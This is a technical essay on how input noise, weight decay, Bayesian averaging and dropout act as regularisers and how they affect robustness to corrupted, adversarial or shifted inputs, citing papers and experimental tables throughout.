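Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended the first result to neural networks. For a network with output f(x), small noise changes the output by roughly the noise times the slope of f, plus a correction for its curvature. Averaging the squared error over the noise therefore adds one term for the slopes and one for the curvature. The curvature term also contains the network's average error at each input. For the best network this error is itself tiny when the noise is small, so Bishop could drop the term. Training with noise then amounts to minimising

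½E(f(x) − y)² + (σ²/2) E Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

In a linear model, the slope ∂f/∂xᵢ is wᵢ, so penalizing the slopes gives the L2 penalty. In a network, the slopes depend on all the layers and vary from input to input, so penalizing them is not the same as penalizing squared weights.

A single unit that computes tanh(10x) shows the difference. Its weight of 10 incurs a large L2 penalty. But at x = 0.3 its output has almost levelled off, with a slope of only about 0.1, so a little noise in x hardly changes it.

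The same unit shows why the slope formula works only for small noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the formula predicts a mean squared change in output of about 0.0009. But about 16% of the time the noise pushes the input below zero, which usually swings the output from near 1 to near −1. The true mean squared change is about 0.5, more than 500 times the prediction. Many ImageNet-C corruptions are too severe for an approximation based on slopes at the clean image.

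The result also changes for a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. For logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability q, Bishop's formula reduces to a penalty of (σ²/2) q(1 − q)‖w‖², averaged over the examples. The factor q(1 − q) is 0.25 when q is 0.5 but about 0.01 when q is 0.99 or 0.01. Input noise therefore penalises large weights much less when they make the model confident, whereas an L2 penalty depends only on the size of the weights.

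In *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, Bishop (1995) recommended regularisation over training with noise for most practical applications. That advice concerned overfitting, so it doesn't imply that a penalty can replace noise when the test images are heavily corrupted.

### The worst perturbation of a given size

Random noise is a mild test, because most of it points in directions that have little effect on the model's output. For a linear model with weights w, the worst perturbation of length ε points along w and changes the output by ε‖w‖. A random perturbation of that length typically changes it by about ε‖w‖/√n, where n is the number of inputs. Halving ‖w‖ halves both changes. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the worst perturbation changes the output about 55 times as much as a typical random one.

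For some models, minimising the worst case turns out to be the same as training with a penalty. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) gives the result for linear regression. Let X be the table of training inputs, and let an adversary change its entries by any amounts whose squares sum to at most γ². The smallest achievable worst-case error then comes from minimising

‖Xw − y‖ + γ‖w‖

This is ridge regression (linear regression with an L2 penalty) except that neither term is squared.

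*Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) proves a similar result for classification. A linear support vector machine separates two classes with a flat boundary. With labels y of +1 or −1, its loss on an example is max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)), which is zero only if the example lies on the correct side of the boundary by some margin. Suppose an adversary can move the training examples by a total distance of c, divided among them in any way. If no flat boundary separates the classes perfectly, minimising the worst-case loss is the same as minimising the ordinary loss plus c‖w‖.

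The proof depends on how the adversary should divide its budget c among the examples. Moving an example by a distance d can raise its loss by at most d‖w‖, and moving a misclassified example straight away from the correct side achieves this maximum. The adversary can therefore raise the total loss by c‖w‖ by using the whole budget on one misclassified example, and no other division does better. The usual squared penalty gives the same set of solutions with a different coefficient.

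The equivalence covers only spherical disturbances, which are equally likely to point in any direction. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor point out that standard regularisation in effect assumes this kind of disturbance, and they suggest studying how the data vary and choosing a penalty to match.

Many attacks on image networks instead limit the change to each pixel. If each input can change by at most ε, the worst change in a linear model's output is ε Σ|wᵢ|. This equals ε for both weights (1, 0) and weights (0.5, 0.5), so the even spread that an L2 penalty favours gives no protection against such an attack.

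### Why the bound is loose in deep networks

A similar bound exists for a network with many layers. Each layer can stretch a perturbation by at most some factor, and common activation functions such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, don't stretch it further. A perturbation of length ε therefore changes the output by at most ε times the product of these factors. Shrinking the weights lowers every factor, which lowers the bound.

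The bound can be much too high when the direction one layer stretches most is not the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer multiplies one input by 2 and another by 0.1, while the second layer multiplies the same two signals by 0.1 and 2. The product of the largest factors is 4, but the two layers together multiply each input by only 0.2. The bound is 20 times too high, and the error can grow with depth, so lowering the bound may do little to reduce the network's actual sensitivity. If batch normalisation follows a layer, shrinking all of a unit's weights equally doesn't change the unit's function.

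### Weight decay against adversarial attacks

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) made an early case for weight decay in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*. Adversarial training means training a model on inputs altered to do as much damage as possible within a set limit. They argued that it protects against some perturbations but tends to make the model more vulnerable to others, whereas weight decay remains stable over a broader range of conditions.

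*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) tested weight decay without adversarial training. It examined whether manipulating the input could change explanations of a network's output, but did not measure accuracy under attack. Networks with decay coefficients from 0.00005 to 0.005 had more stable explanations than a network without decay, at similar accuracy. Above 0.01, accuracy fell drastically.

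Most later work combines weight decay with adversarial training, and there the strength of the decay matters a great deal. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, found that a slightly different value could reduce accuracy under attack by more than 7%, enough to outweigh the gains that many new defences had reported. *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) varied the coefficient over a narrow range on CIFAR-10, with these accuracies in per cent:

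| Weight decay | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 82.50 | 48.28 |
| 0.0004 | 85.00 | 49.69 |
| 0.0005 | 85.39 | 54.14 |
| 0.0006 | 84.06 | 52.67 |
| 0.0007 | 83.75 | 49.69 |

The same weight decay gives the best clean accuracy and the best accuracy under attack, but across the values tested, accuracy under attack varies by almost six points and clean accuracy by less than three. Someone who tuned the decay only roughly on clean images could easily lose several points of accuracy under attack. That accuracy rises with the decay up to 0.0005 and then falls, so a smaller ‖w‖ is not all that matters.

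Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2023), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, traced this pattern through training. With weak decay, accuracy under attack on held-out images rose and then fell as the network overfitted to the attacks in its training set. Strong decay prevented the overfitting but also kept the network from fitting the training images. Ghiasi and colleagues therefore let the coefficient change at every step:

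λₜ = k · ‖∇L‖ / ‖w‖

The constant k, about 0.02 in most of their experiments, sets the size of the decay step relative to the gradient step. When the loss gradient is large, the decay is strong, and when the gradient is small, the decay is weak too. They tuned both methods on six datasets, using adversarial training throughout. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset | Clean, fixed decay | Clean, adaptive | Attacked, fixed decay | Attacked, adaptive |
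|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.31 | 87.08 | 45.19 | 50.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.15 | 61.39 | 22.53 | 27.15 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 47.87 | 48.46 | 16.73 | 19.74 |
| Street View house numbers | 92.04 | 93.04 | 44.16 | 47.10 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 83.96 | 85.42 | 78.73 | 79.24 |
| Flowers | 90.98 | 90.39 | 32.35 | 39.22 |

Adaptive decay raised accuracy under attack on all six datasets and clean accuracy on five. It also narrowed the gap between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack on every dataset except FashionMNIST, so better clean accuracy alone doesn't explain most of the gain in robustness.

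Part of adaptive decay's advantage comes from fixed decay's poor performance in long training. After 200 passes through CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack in one set of runs was 50.0% with adaptive decay and 45.7% with fixed decay. After only 50 passes, the figures were 49.5% and 48.0%. On ImageNet, where these networks don't overfit, Ghiasi and colleagues found almost no difference, with 26.84% for the best adaptive setting and 26.71% for the best fixed one.

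Adaptive decay also produced much smaller weights, with an overall norm of 7.1 on CIFAR-10 compared with 35.6 under fixed decay. But in normalised layers, smaller weights mainly increase the effective step size, so the better results may come from changes in how the network trains rather than from lower sensitivity to the inputs. Every network in the table had trained on attacked images, so the experiment shows that weight decay can improve adversarial training but doesn't show whether it can replace it.

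### Inputs that never vary in training

The best explanation of how an L2 penalty could protect a network against ordinary corruption comes from a study of Bayesian neural networks. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) examines why these networks often did worse than ordinary ones on shifted data, even though many researchers had expected them to cope well with it.

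A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data, and updates it with the training data. To classify an image, it averages the predictions of many networks drawn from the updated distribution. Ordinary training with an L2 penalty instead looks for the MAP solution, the single most probable setting of the weights under that distribution. A Gaussian prior with variance α² corresponds to a penalty coefficient λ = 1/(nα²) on the average loss over n examples. With 50,000 images and a variance of 0.01, λ is 0.002.

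The MNIST digits show how the two methods come apart. Pixels near the edge of the image are black, with a value of zero, in every training example. The argument about these "dead pixels" has three steps:

1. A dead pixel contributes zero to every first-layer sum, so its weight gets no gradient from the training data.
2. Under ordinary training with an L2 penalty, only the decay acts on the weight, which shrinks towards zero. Under Bayesian averaging, the weight keeps its prior distribution and takes a different random value in each sampled network.
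3. At test time, noise turns some of the dead pixels grey. The MAP network multiplies them by zero and ignores them. Each sampled network multiplies them by random weights and passes the result on to the next layer.

Averaging over many sampled networks doesn't remove the damage. In a linear model, the random contributions would cancel in the average, and Izmailov and colleagues show that the averaged prediction then equals the MAP prediction. In a network, nonlinear units distort each contribution before averaging, so the contributions no longer cancel.

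The argument about black pixels applies to any weighted combination of the inputs that stays constant across the training data, because the data can't determine the weights along that direction. Two identical inputs are the simplest case, since their difference is always zero. The weights (1, 0) are the sum of (0.5, 0.5), which the data determine, and (0.5, −0.5), which has no effect on any training prediction. An L2 penalty removes the second part and leaves (0.5, 0.5), which passes on only half the noise. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter all over an image, the relevant combinations are those that stay constant across all small patches.

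By the same reasoning, random noise should do the most harm, because it makes every combination of pixels vary, including those that were constant in training. Shifting a digit sideways should do less harm because it leaves the digit's small patches almost unchanged, and Bayesian convolutional networks did cope well with shifted digits.

Izmailov and colleagues tested this mechanism by adding noise to MNIST images only along certain directions. Noise along the 50 directions with the least variation in the training images barely affected the MAP network but badly affected the Bayesian one. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions with the most variation. The penalty's special protection is therefore limited to directions in which the training data barely vary. In other directions, the network can't classify digits without its weights, so the penalty doesn't remove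 them.

### Results on corrupted images

The most striking result concerns CIFAR-10 images at the highest level of pixelation. A MAP network classified 69% of them correctly and a Bayesian average only 44%, although the Bayesian average was more than five points better on clean images. Izmailov and colleagues also compared the methods on MNIST, using a fully connected network, with these accuracies in per cent:

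| Test images | MAP | Bayesian average |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5 | 98.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6 | 43.2 |
| Brightness | 50.6 | 22.3 |
| Rescaling | 77.6 | 69.5 |
| Edges only | 68.0 | 63.3 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.1 |
| Added stripe | 34.1 | 34.8 |

The clean accuracies are nearly equal, so the differences on corrupted images reflect robustness rather than general accuracy. But the MAP network isn't robust in absolute terms. It lost 28 points under Gaussian noise and 48 points when the images were brighter, even though its weights for the dead pixels should have been close to zero. A cruder Bayesian approximation that treats the weights as independent did better than MAP on brightness, with 68.9%.

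Small training sets leave more directions unused, and the results fit this too. With 50 training digits, the MAP network classified 66.4% of clean test digits correctly, compared with 53.4% for the Bayesian average. With 1,000 training digits, both were about 90% accurate.

An L2 penalty gives no protection when the misleading input varies in training. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by adding pixels to the MNIST training images that revealed the correct digit, then leaving them out at test time. These pixels produce strong gradients, so the penalty doesn't drive their weights to zero. With a convolutional network, test accuracy was 48.6% for MAP and 64.3% for the Bayesian average.

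Neither MAP nor Bayesian averaging was consistently better on images from new sources. Convolutional networks trained on MNIST and tested on photographed house numbers did nearly 20 points better with MAP. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL-10, another set of photographs, Bayesian averaging did better.

If unused directions are the problem, the penalty should be strongest along them. Izmailov and colleagues designed a first-layer prior that allows large weights only along directions in which the training inputs vary. On noisy MNIST digits, it raised a convolutional network's accuracy under Bayesian averaging from 32.7% to 58.3%. It didn't help with the pixels that revealed the label, because those vary a lot in training.

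### Strong decay compared with weak decay

The comparison between MAP and Bayesian averaging doesn't show how much the penalty contributes, because both methods use a prior that favours small weights. They differ in whether they choose one setting of the weights or average over many. Measuring the effect of weight decay requires varying the decay and keeping everything else fixed.

Izmailov and colleagues tested L2 penalties with coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 on corrupted MNIST digits. The penalty improved accuracy on some corruptions, including Gaussian noise, but networks with no penalty were still competitive because training normally starts from small random weights. Without decay, the weights on pixels that are always zero in training stay at their starting values, which are already close to zero. In their experiments without a penalty, smaller starting weights gave better accuracy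 on most corruptions.

With a typical small decay coefficient, training may end while a weight that gets no gradient is still far from the MAP solution's value of exactly zero. With the settings used earlier to illustrate weight decay, such a weight still has over a third of its starting value after 100,000 steps. With ten times the decay, it has less than 0.01%.

The dead-pixel argument is therefore sound. An L2 penalty does remove leftover weights that could amplify noise, but it helps less in practice than the gap between 69% and 44% suggests, because ordinary training rarely leaves such weights large.

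### When shrinking is the wrong correction

So far the shift has added variation that the model should ignore. A model with one input shows what happens otherwise. Suppose that x has variance 1 and that y = x exactly, so the true slope is 1. With an L2 penalty and plenty of data, the learned slope is

w = 1 / (1 + λ)

which is the one-input case of a formula that *TRACE* (2026) uses to study ridge regression under shift.

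First, let corruption add noise of variance 0.5 to the input at test time. The expected squared error is (w − 1)² + 0.5w², which is smallest at w = 2/3. The best penalty is therefore λ = 0.5, the same as the noise variance. Now suppose instead that the inputs stay clean but the true slope at test time is 1.25. The error is then (w − 1.25)², and the best learned slope is 1.25, which requires λ = −0.2. A negative penalty rewards large weights instead of punishing them. The table compares the three settings:

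| Penalty | Learned slope | Error on clean data | Error with noisy inputs | Error with steeper slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| λ = −0.2 | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.00 |

An L2 penalty suits shifts that make the inputs less predictive of the answer than they were in training, such as added noise. If the inputs become more predictive, the penalty shrinks the weights when they should be larger. The penalty that suits noisy inputs makes the error more than five times as large when the slope is steeper, and it also somewhat reduces accuracy on clean data.

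### When the inputs spread in new directions

An L2 penalty can do harm under covariate shift, even though the relation between input and answer stays the same. Shrinking a weight introduces an error that grows with the variance of the input at test time. In the one-input model, λ = 0.5 gives an error of 0.11 on clean data, and 0.44 if the test inputs have variance 4 instead of 1. The unpenalised model makes no error in either case.

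That example assumes unlimited, error-free training data, which makes any penalty look harmful. Krogh and Hertz's formula allows for errors in the training answers. It gives the expected squared error in a learned weight as (λ²u² + as²)/(λ + a)², where u is the true weight, a is the variance of the training inputs, and s² is the variance of the errors in those answers.

For a direction that hardly varies in training (a = 0.01), with u = 1 and s² = 0.2, the squared error in the weight is 0.95 with the best penalty, λ = 0.2, and 20 with no penalty. In clean test data, where the variance along this direction is also 0.01, these errors add only 0.0095 and 0.2 to the squared error of the predictions. If the variance rises to 1 at test time, they add 0.95 and 20. The penalised model makes almost no use of this direction, but the unpenalised model does far worse because it fitted noise in the training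 answers there.

A penalty of λ = 0.2 becomes much too strong when the training answers are accurate. With s² = 0.002, it raises the squared error in the weight from 0.2 to 0.91, while the best penalty, λ = 0.002, lowers it to 0.17. A penalty that is too strong for the shifted data is hard to detect from the clean test data, which barely vary along this direction.

*Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) proves related results for ridge regression with more inputs than examples. Ridge regression can still do well if the test data vary little along the "minor" directions, which are those with little variation in training. If the test data vary a lot along them, the error grows, and in some cases the excess error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many examples. Principal component regression has an advantage in such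 cases because it keeps only the directions of greatest variation and gives the rest a weight of zero. When the minor directions contain only noise, the L2 penalty shrinks their weights too little.

As with dead pixels, a weight of zero is right only if the new variation is unrelated to the answer, and we can't tell from the training data whether it will be.

### When the best penalty is negative

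Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, work out the sign of the best penalty for ridge regression in general. They let the number of inputs and the number of examples grow together in a fixed ratio, and allow almost any distribution for the data. Their main results are:

| What changes at test time | Fewer inputs than examples | More inputs than examples |
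|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Never negative | Can be negative |
| The distribution of the inputs | Never negative | Can be negative |
| The relation between inputs and answer | Can be negative | Can be negative |

With fewer inputs than examples, a covariate shift alone therefore never makes a negative penalty the best choice, but a change in the relation between inputs and answers can. This happens, for example, when the training answers contain almost no noise and the true weights grow at test time, as in the one-input example. In a simulation with half as many inputs as examples, Patil and colleagues doubled the true weights at test time, and the best penalty was negative.

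With more inputs than examples, a negative penalty can be best even without any shift, because the model shrinks its weights even with no penalty. When λ is close to zero, ridge regression finds the smallest weights that fit the data, as in Krogh and Hertz's analysis. If the inputs are independent and equally variable, and there are 1.5 times as many inputs as examples, each fitted weight is on average only two-thirds of its true value, the same shrinkage that λ = 0.5 caused in the one-input model. A negative penalty undoes some of this shrinkage but makes the model fit more noise.

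Covariate shift can make the best L2 penalty negative. Patil and colleagues prove this for training inputs that vary equally in all directions, when label noise is low and the test inputs vary especially strongly along the true weight vector. Shrinkage causes errors along that vector, so the shift increases their effect on test error. If instead the test inputs vary equally in all directions, the best penalty is positive.

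Patil and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They used ridge regression to predict the value of MNIST digits and removed more and more digits from the test set. The best penalty was 1.03 with all digits present, 0.48 without the 4s, zero without the 3s and 4s, and −0.48 without the 2s, 3s and 4s. Removing the 1s as well made it more negative.

These penalties are the best choices when the test distribution is already known. Patil and colleagues don't offer a general way to find them from training data, but they identify one case where knowing the shift is unnecessary. If the true weights are random and no direction tends to have larger weights than another, the same penalty is best for every covariate shift, and tuning on clean data finds it.

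In Krogh and Hertz's formula, the best λ for each direction is s²/u², where u is the true weight, so it doesn't depend on the variance a. A covariate shift changes only how much each direction contributes to the total error. If the true weights are all the same size, every direction has the same best λ, and the shift leaves the best overall λ unchanged. When the weights differ in size, so does the best λ. With s² = 0.2, it is 0.2 for a weight of 1 but 20 for a weight of 0.1. A shift that makes the test data vary more along directions with large true weights therefore lowers the best overall λ, and a shift towards directions with small ones raises it.

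## What does dropout penalise, and which missing or noisy inputs does it prepare a network for?

An L2 penalty depends only on the weights, whereas dropout's penalty also depends on the training data, because removing an input or unit changes the prediction only if it was contributing to it. Dropout therefore discourages heavy reliance on any single active input, which prepares the network well for missing inputs. It puts much less penalty on the weights of inputs that were inactive in training, and noise added to those inputs can cause large errors.

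### The penalty in linear regression

Suppose that dropout acts directly on the inputs of a linear model. Each input xⱼ becomes mⱼxⱼ/(1 − p), where mⱼ is its random mask. The average is still xⱼ, and the variance is

xⱼ² · (1/(1 − p) − 1) = xⱼ² · p/(1 − p)

The masks are independent, so the variance of the prediction w·x is the sum of the variances of its terms. For squared error, this variance simply adds to the expected error, as it did with additive input noise. Averaging over the training examples gives

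error with dropout = error without dropout + p/(1 − p) · Σⱼ wⱼ²aⱼ

where aⱼ is the mean of xⱼ² in the training data. The factor p/(1 − p) is 0.25 at a dropout rate of 0.2, 1 at 0.5 and 9 at 0.9.

Suppose one input has typical values around 1 and another has values around 10, so that a is 1 for the first and 100 for the second. With weights of 1 and 0.1, they contribute equally to the prediction. The L2 penalty is 1² = 1 for the first weight and 0.1² = 0.01 for the second. The dropout penalty at p = 0.5 is 1 × 1 = 1 for the first and 0.01 × 100 = 1 for the second. If the second input is recorded in a unit ten times as large, its values fall to around 1, and its weight has to rise to 1 to keep the prediction the same. The L2 penalty on that weight then rises a hundredfold, while the dropout penalty doesn't change.

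Helmbold and Long (2016), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, prove that in deep networks too, rescaling the inputs doesn't change how well the best dropout solution fits the data, but does change how well the best weight-decay solution fits. Their result applies to networks with ReLU units, squared error, and dropout on both inputs and hidden units.

Moving an input's zero point, however, does change the penalty, because aⱼ is a mean square and not a variance. A temperature that averages 20°C with a standard deviation of 5 has a mean square of 425. In kelvins the mean square is about 86,000, so the penalty on the same weight is roughly 200 times as large. Dropping the input sets it to 0°C in the first case and to absolute zero in the second, which is a much larger change from the average temperature.

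The penalised solution is a form of ridge regression in which each input's penalty is proportional to its mean square, as Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal*, point out. If the inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero, dropout shrinks every weight to (1 − p) times its unpenalised value, however large or small the input is. An L2 penalty shrinks it to a/(a + λ) times that value, which is close to zero for a faint input. The table compares them for two inputs whose true weights are both 1:

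| Training | Weight on strong input (a = 1) | Weight on faint input (a = 0.01) | Error added by noise of variance 1 on the faint input |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| L2, λ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Dropout, p = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Both methods give the strong input the same weight, but L2 shrinks the faint input's weight almost to zero and dropout doesn't. Dropout's larger weight on the faint input is a weakness if that input picks up noise, but an advantage if the input starts to vary more while keeping the same relationship to the target as in training. If its variance rose from 0.01 to 1, the faint input would add about 0.98 to the L2 model's error but only 0.25 to the dropout model's.

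### Rare but decisive features

For logistic regression with output q, Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, approximate the dropout penalty by expanding the loss to second order. They get

½ · p/(1 − p) · Σᵢ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) Σⱼ xᵢⱼ²wⱼ²

where i runs over the training examples. Additive input noise also brings in the factor q(1 − q), but there it multiplies the whole of ‖w‖². Here an example adds to the charge for wⱼ only if feature j is present in it, and it adds little if the model is confident about that example.

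A spam filter's inputs might record which words occur in a message. Suppose one word occurs in half of all messages, and the filter typically gives those messages a spam probability of q = 0.5. Leaving out the common factor, dropout's penalty per message on that word's weight w is 0.5 × 0.25 × w² = 0.125w². Another word with the same weight occurs in one message in 1,000, and the filter predicts the class of those messages with 99% probability. The penalty on its weight is 0.001 × 0.0099 × w², or about 0.00001w². L2 penalises both weights equally.

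The rare word needs a smaller penalty because it can reduce the training loss in only one message per 1,000, and a penalty that ignores frequency easily outweighs such a small gain. With dropout, both the gain and the penalty shrink as the word gets rarer.

Wager and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 50 useful features, each active in 4% of examples, and 1,000 useless features that were always active. They gave all the features the same mean square so that correcting for scale alone couldn't give dropout an advantage. With 75 training examples, dropout classified 73% of the test examples that contained a useful feature correctly, compared with 66% for an L2 penalty. Accuracy over all test examples was 55% with dropout and 53% with L2, because four out of five examples contained no useful feature. On six real text-classification tasks, dropout beat the L2 penalty by 0.6 to 1.9 percentage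 points.

These are all gains on clean data. Under distribution shift, a rare word that becomes common will already have a large weight because of the same leniency. That could help if the word still means the same thing, but hurt if its meaning has changed.

### Features that are always zero in training

In the extreme case of a rare feature, xⱼ is zero in every training example, so aⱼ is zero and dropout does not penalise wⱼ, whatever its size. As with the dead pixels, the training loss provides no gradient either, so without an L2 penalty the weight stays at its initial value.

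This seems to conflict with an argument by Izmailov and colleagues about Monte Carlo dropout, which keeps dropout on at test time and uses the spread of the predictions to estimate uncertainty. They argue that dead pixels should not cause the problems for Monte Carlo dropout that they cause for Bayesian averaging. The trained network is still approximately a MAP solution, they say, so its predictions don't depend on those pixels, even when some of its units are dropped.

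The argument is sound, but the protection comes from the L2 penalty (the "MAP" part), not from dropout. Without the penalty, dead pixels that started with large random weights would keep them, however much dropout the training used. In practice the starting weights are usually small, so a network trained with dropout alone is probably less vulnerable than the formula suggests.

Dropout on the inputs does constrain the weights along some other unused directions. If two inputs are always equal in training, dropout often removes one and keeps the other, so the division of weight between them affects the training loss. As with an L2 penalty, an equal split gives the smallest penalty. Dropout only in the hidden layers has no such direct effect, because it never removes one input without the other.

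The dropout penalty for logistic regression doesn't depend on labels, so it can be computed on unlabelled data. Wager and colleagues computed part of it on unlabelled text, and accuracy rose on five of their six tasks. Unlabelled examples from the setting where the model will be used could in principle let dropout penalise features that never appear in the labelled set. But Wager and colleagues took their unlabelled text from the same sources as the labelled text, so they didn't test this use of dropout.

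### Dropout in hidden layers

In a network with one hidden layer and squared error, the same calculation works with the hidden units in place of the inputs. Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout: Explicit Forms and Capacity Control*, give the exact penalty:

p/(1 − p) · Σⱼ ‖uⱼ‖² · mean(hⱼ²)

where hⱼ is the output of hidden unit j and uⱼ is the vector of its outgoing weights.

The network learns the hidden activation hⱼ, whereas the data fix the input xⱼ. Suppose a ReLU unit has one incoming weight of 1 and one outgoing weight of 1. Changing these weights to 10 and 0.1 affects neither the unit's contribution to the output nor the dropout penalty, but it raises the sum of squared weights from 2 to about 100. Helmbold and Long show that whole layers can be rescaled in the same way, so a small dropout penalty doesn't imply small weights.

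Arora and colleagues prove a stronger version that doesn't involve rebalancing weights. For any number C, there is a dataset and a one-unit network with a dropout penalty of at most 1 and a weight vector longer than C. This can happen when the weights are large only along directions in which the training data hardly vary. A low dropout penalty therefore indicates that the network is stable around its training data, but it is little evidence of stability on inputs that vary more along those directions.

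For deeper networks the penalty has no such simple form. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, approximate it by treating dropout as a small disturbance δ to a layer's output h. If ℓ(h) is the loss as a function of that layer, with gradient g and matrix of second derivatives H, then

ℓ(h + δ) ≈ ℓ(h) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The disturbance averages to zero, which removes the middle term. The masks are independent, so only the diagonal of H survives in the last one, and the average increase in loss is

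½ · p/(1 − p) · Σⱼ Hⱼⱼhⱼ²

Wei and colleagues then drop the part of H that comes from the curvature of the network itself. For a network with a single output f and a loss of half the squared error, that leaves

½ · p/(1 − p) · Σⱼ hⱼ² (∂f/∂hⱼ)²

Bishop's formula for small additive noise has the slopes (∂f/∂xᵢ)² without the activity in front, so additive noise penalises a steep slope everywhere, while dropout penalises it only where the unit is active. In a classifier, the penalty also gives more weight to slopes that affect classes whose predicted probability is not close to 0 or 1, much like the factor q(1 − q) above.

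The expansion assumes a small disturbance, but at p = 0.5 the disturbance is as large as the signal. The exact penalty can even be negative, as in a network studied by Helmbold and Long. It has two inputs and two hidden ReLU units, all weights are 1, and p = 0.5 for both inputs and hidden units. On the input (1, −1) the signals cancel and the output is 0, so if the correct answer is 8, the squared error is 64. With dropout, the mask sometimes removes the −1 and keeps the 1, which can raise the output to 4 or 8. The average error falls to 54, so the penalty is −10. If the correct answer were 0, the same noise would add 6 to the error. In a deep network, dropout can therefore favour noisy units, and the penalty depends on the labels. Helmbold and Long also found cases in which the dropout penalty grows exponentially with depth while the L2 penalty grows only about linearly.

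### A changed objective and noisier gradients

All these formulas describe the loss averaged over every possible mask. Training draws one mask per example at each step, so dropout also makes the gradients noisier. Wei and colleagues call the change in the average loss dropout's explicit effect and the consequence of the noisier gradients its implicit effect.

To separate them, they averaged the loss over k masks per example before each step, which leaves the objective unchanged but divides the variance of the dropout noise in the gradient by k. For recurrent language models trained on two small collections of text, larger values of k gave clearly worse predictions on held-out text. Performance recovered when they added noise of the right size back into the gradients, so the noise itself was improving the predictions.

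They also replaced dropout with formulas for each effect. On Penn Treebank, a collection of fewer than a million words, the perplexities on held-out text were:

| Training | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No dropout | about 120 |
| Tuned L2 penalty | 112.0 |
| Explicit penalty only | 84.5 |
| Explicit penalty and gradient noise | 73.0 |
| Ordinary dropout | 73.8 |

Most of the gain comes from the explicit penalty, so the second-order formula describes a real effect despite its assumptions. Its weighting by confidence was essential. When Wei and colleagues weighted all possible next words equally, perplexity was 108.8 even after careful tuning, hardly better than with an L2 penalty.

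The implicit effect seems to matter mainly when data are scarce. For a transformer trained on 103 million words, averaging over four masks gave a perplexity of 23.1, about the same as the 23.4 for ordinary dropout. With a fifth of the text, averaging made perplexity slightly worse, raising it from 46.1 to 47.4. Since the test text came from the same source as the training text, we can't tell from these experiments which effect, if either, carries over to shifted data.

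### What remains of the co-adaptation story

The original argument for dropout was that it keeps units from depending on particular other units. The formulas support part of this argument. If the contribution of unit j is |uⱼ| times the typical size of hⱼ, the penalty is the sum of the squared contributions. For a given total contribution, the penalty is smallest when all units contribute equally. For example, the penalty is 4 when four units contribute 1 each, and 16 when one unit contributes all 4.

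Arora and colleagues measured how evenly these contributions were spread in two-layer networks trained to distinguish handwritten 4s from 7s. Higher dropout rates made the contributions more even. Training without dropout also tended to make them fairly even, and a given dropout rate had less effect in wider networks.

They conclude that dropout breaks co-adaptation, by which they mean that a few units dominate. But units can contribute equally and still be useless without each other. Helmbold and Long give examples in which the correct output is just the sum of the inputs, yet dropout still produces negative weights, whose effects other weights have to offset. They reasonably regard this as a kind of co-adaptation.

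The lighter penalty on rare features is also conditional. Wager and colleagues note that it applies only if the features that occur with a rare feature help to make the model confident. Dropout can therefore favour features that work together. I would still say that dropout discourages dependence on any one unit, but not that it makes each unit useful by itself.

### Training for missing inputs

When an input goes missing, a linear model loses that input's contribution wⱼxⱼ, and the dropout penalty is built from these contributions. Globerson and Roweis (2006) studied the same problem before dropout existed, in *Nightmare at Test Time*. They were concerned that a classifier might put too much weight on one feature and then be used on data where that feature is missing, for example because a sensor has failed. They considered ordinary regularisation too generic because it spreads the weight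 without regard to the task. Their method finds the classifier that does best under the most damaging deletions, and they applied it to spam filtering and handwritten digits.

Dropout prepares a network for average deletions of its inputs rather than the worst ones. Van der Maaten and colleagues compared training for average and worst-case deletions in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014) by deleting pixels from MNIST test digits. Classifiers trained on the average over random deletions made fewer errors than both standard classifiers and Globerson and Roweis's worst-case method. Worst-case training is probably too cautious for ordinary failures, but it might do better against a real adversary.

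Suppose that eight sensors all report the same quantity, which the model should output. An unpenalised model may put a weight of 1 on one sensor and ignore the rest, so it can lose its entire output if that sensor fails. With input dropout at p = 0.2, the best weights are about 0.12 on each sensor, and one sensor's failure reduces the output by one-eighth.

Dropout also has a worst-case guarantee. Blanchet and colleagues consider linear and logistic regression, among other models, and let an adversary multiply each input by an independent random factor that averages 1 and lies between 0 and 1/(1 − p). They prove that dropout noise is the most harmful choice. Because the loss curves upwards, pushing the factor to its two extremes raises the average loss more than anything in between. At p = 0.5, a factor spread evenly between 0 and 2 adds only a third as much squared error as dropout does.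 The training loss with dropout is therefore an upper limit on the loss under any such disturbance of the training data.

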